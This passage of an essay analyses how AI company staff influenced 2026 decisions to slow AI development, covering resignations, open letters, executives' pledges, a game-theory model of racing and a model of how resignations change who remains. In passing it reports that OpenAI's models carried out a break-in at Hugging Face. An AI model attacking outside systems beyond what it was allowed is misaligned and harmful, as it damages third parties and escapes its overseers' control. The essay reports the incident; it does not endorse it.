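Two senior colleagues supported his account of staff opinion. Evan Hubinger gave his estimate of more than 10 per cent and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads an Anthropic team working on overseeing models, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." Marks's claim conflicts with the complaint by some employees in November that executives had lost touch with the severity of the risks. Both could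 be right if executives are concerned in general but underestimate how badly particular models behave, or if they are concerned but carry on anyway.

Coxon asked his colleagues to choose between putting their heads down and taking the opportunity to "call for different conditions", rather than simply telling them to resign. Many seem to have chosen to call for change. The Irish Times reported that in the days after his post, staff urged executives at several companies to pause development, though some joked that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed.

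That week Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to create stronger safeguards and to help workers "hold a company to its safety commitments". She suggested that people who stayed in their jobs should think about how to use the leverage that gave them. An organisation with members at several companies could still be active when a company quietly drops a promise, and Google's protesters had no such organisation. It is unclear how many current employees have joined the coalition, so its leverage is hard to judge.

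### Amodei's essay and Altman's pledge

Four days after Coxon's post, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He had long argued that Anthropic could make its rivals more careful by building safe models and succeeding commercially. He now thought investing in safety would not be enough unless models also improved more slowly, so that work on preventing harm could keep up. One of his reasons was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer.

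Altman had told OpenAI's staff that same week that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, and that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become normal until there were widely recognised safety standards. He quickly agreed with Amodei's essay. Anthropic had committed to giving outside evaluators a place inside the company, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI has so far only partly kept that promise in its agreements with evaluators. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk also supported Amodei's call.

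Anthropic took more concrete steps in November. It delayed pretraining its next leading model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. It also introduced an experimental 14-day wait after training each new model, during which staff may not use the model for capabilities research on the next one. More than 100 employees moved from its main capabilities teams to alignment and security. In the essay announcing these measures, Amodei also called for laws letting regulators block the training or release of models without adequate safeguards.

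Pachocki proposed industry-wide limits on AI development that autumn. According to Zvi's *AI #197*, OpenAI also published a record of its models' perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, as a possible way to track and help pace progress. The record is at least an attempt at the kind of technical tool the July signatories had asked for.

### Whether staff caused the change

Nolan wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused some training partly in response to the July letter and the growing concern behind it. The order of events is consistent with this but also suggests other causes.

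| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June | Anthropic publishes research pointing to the need for tools to pace AI |
| 16–21 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in, and OpenAI admits its models were responsible |
| 28 July | *Pacing the Frontier* appears; Altman says in a podcast that AI development may need pacing |
| August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training; Anthropic describes pauses of its own |
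| 6 September | Pachocki supports voluntary slowing and binding rules |
| 8 September | Coxon announces his resignation |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes his essay, and Altman agrees with it |
| November | Anthropic announces its six-week delay |

The models' break-ins are a simpler explanation for the August pauses than the letter. Both companies gave them as reasons for pausing, and OpenAI had a second reason, Astra's abilities. According to Zvi, Altman was already describing some restrictions at OpenAI in a podcast at about the time the letter appeared. Executives might well have made the same decisions without the letter.

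Staff more plausibly influenced the September statements. Amodei published his essay four days after Coxon's post, while employees were lobbying their executives. But he could have begun writing it earlier, and he had signed the letter in July. Altman had also said in July that the world might have to pace AI. Coxon and his colleagues may therefore have affected when and how forcefully the two men spoke more than what they believed. Musk supported the essay even though hardly any of his staff seem to have signed the letter, so executives evidently did not need much visible pressure from their own employees to endorse a slowdown in principle.

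Senators Bernie Sanders and Josh Hawley, who usually disagree, both called for investigations and regulation. Staff pressure contributed to this, since Congressman Ro Khanna described the employees' warnings as a wake-up call to Congress. If executives then acted because they feared new laws, the staff would have influenced them indirectly. Companies about to sell shares must also disclose serious risks to investors, which makes it harder for executives to dismiss such warnings in public.

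The companies also had a commercial interest in slowing down together. Suppose each of two companies gets 4 if it races while the other slows down, 3 if both slow down, 2 if both race, and 1 if it slows down alone. Each does better by racing whatever the other does (4 instead of 3, or 2 instead of 1), so both race and get 2, even though both would get 3 by slowing down together. An executive in this position can sincerely ask for a joint slowdown while continuing to train new models. In September, OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra on 28 August, a month after endorsing the letter.

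Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, wrote that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. The company had just had two profitable quarters in a row and was preparing to go public. A company in the lead can benefit from a joint slowdown because its rivals get less chance to catch up. Karpf concluded that AI companies should not regulate themselves. His argument does not show that Amodei was insincere, since a policy can be good for both Anthropic and the world.

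Steps that a company takes alone and that hurt its business are better evidence of real concern. Anthropic's six-week delay is the best example. Amodei wrote that it was not caused by a security incident or a credible suspicion of one. This makes other motives more likely, including pressure from staff, though he did not give that as a reason. But Anthropic announced the delay in the month of its stock market listing, when a reputation for care was valuable, and outsiders can't tell how much the delay hurt its business.

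Staff may have more influence when they choose an employer than when they sign a letter. Amodei wrote in his November essay that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He claimed that the other companies almost always became much more interested in that practice once a few candidates had mentioned it. Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* supported the idea but pointed out that applicants who want to impress Anthropic may praise its safety practices to show that they fit in, which would lead its rivals to overestimate how much those practices matter to recruits.

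The evidence suggests that the incidents were the main cause of the summer's pauses, and staff helped make it acceptable for executives to discuss a slowdown in public. Minutes of the leadership meetings, or early drafts of Amodei's essay, could show whether staff did more than that.

### How resignations change who remains

A resignation in protest removes a worried person from the company. Suppose 300 of a company's 1,000 employees are worried about safety. Each year a tenth of the worried employees leave and nobody else does. The company replaces everyone who leaves, and a fifth of the replacements are worried. If W is the number of worried employees this year, next year's number is:

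0.9W + 0.2 × 0.1W = 0.92W

The number of worried employees falls from 300 to 276 after one year, 254 after two and about 234 after three. Their share of the staff falls from 30 to about 23 per cent, even though nobody has changed their mind and management has not pushed anyone out. A petition that needed signatures from a quarter of the staff to be taken seriously could have reached that threshold at the start but not three years later.

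Resignations can also persuade the people who stay. In the first year of this example, 30 worried employees leave and 6 worried replacements arrive, a net loss of 24. If the resignations made 24 of the 700 other employees worried, or about 3.4 per cent, that would offset the loss. A resignation as widely discussed as Coxon's could plausibly do that, but not one that nobody hears about, perhaps because of an exit agreement.

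Rapid hiring can reduce the share of worried employees more than resignations do. The same company might double in size in a year by hiring 1,000 people, with nobody leaving. If a fifth of the recruits were worried, the company would have 500 worried employees out of 2,000. Their share would have fallen from 30 to 25 per cent in one year, slightly more than resignations would have reduced it in two.

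OpenAI lost many of its safety staff in 2024. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who co-led the superalignment team, left in May, and the company then broke up the team. Leike wrote publicly that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Schulman left in August. That month, Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune that about half of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety had left. Miles Brundage, who advised the company on how ready it and the world were for AGI, left in October, and OpenAI disbanded his team as well.

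The roughly 15 people OpenAI lost had been responsible for noticing certain dangers and arguing about them with management, and they knew the history of earlier arguments. Their departure would hardly affect the average opinion at a company of OpenAI's size, but equally worried replacements might still need a year to learn whom to persuade. OpenAI did hire or keep other outspoken safety researchers, including the three it dismissed in October 2026.

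Some who left in 2024 joined a competitor. Leike and Schulman both went to Anthropic, though Schulman later left. If enough people do this, worried staff become concentrated at one developer and scarce at the others. Trask's figures fit that pattern, since the share of staff who signed was about three times as high at Anthropic as at OpenAI, but Amodei's signature may have contributed as much to the difference. Whether this concentration is good for safety depends on which company builds the most dangerous model. For example, even great care at Anthropic would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

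### Leaving or staying

People who leave can speak more freely, and those who give up money to do so are more convincing. They also stop contributing to work they think is dangerous. Coxon said in November that only political action would slow the companies down, and a former employee can campaign for a law without needing approval from the company's communications department. But his information is becoming outdated, because by November he could no longer see how Anthropic's newest models behaved, unlike the staff who talked to Axios that month.

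Employees who stay can still affect particular decisions. The researchers who flagged the problems with GPT-6.1 Astra could test it only because they worked at OpenAI. Employees who stay can also sign future letters as current staff, and the company still has reason to fear losing them.

Hirschman saw a danger in this reasoning. Writing about American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but did not resign, he argued that people in powerful organisations tend to overestimate their own influence. The worse the organisation's behaviour becomes, the more important it seems to stay and prevent something even worse, so they keep postponing their resignation. Staying can also help the leaders, who can cite the critics' presence as proof that they have considered every objection. An AI company could use its worried safety researchers in the same way.

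Whether it is better to resign or stay probably depends on the job. Coxon worked on pretraining, which makes models more capable, so Anthropic lost little direct safety work when he left. If a safety tester resigns, the company may release the same model on the same day with one fewer person looking for its faults. She has a stronger case for staying, as long as somebody acts on what she finds. If nobody does, she and her colleagues could agree to all resign after a specific event, such as a release after a failed safety test, and tell management in advance.
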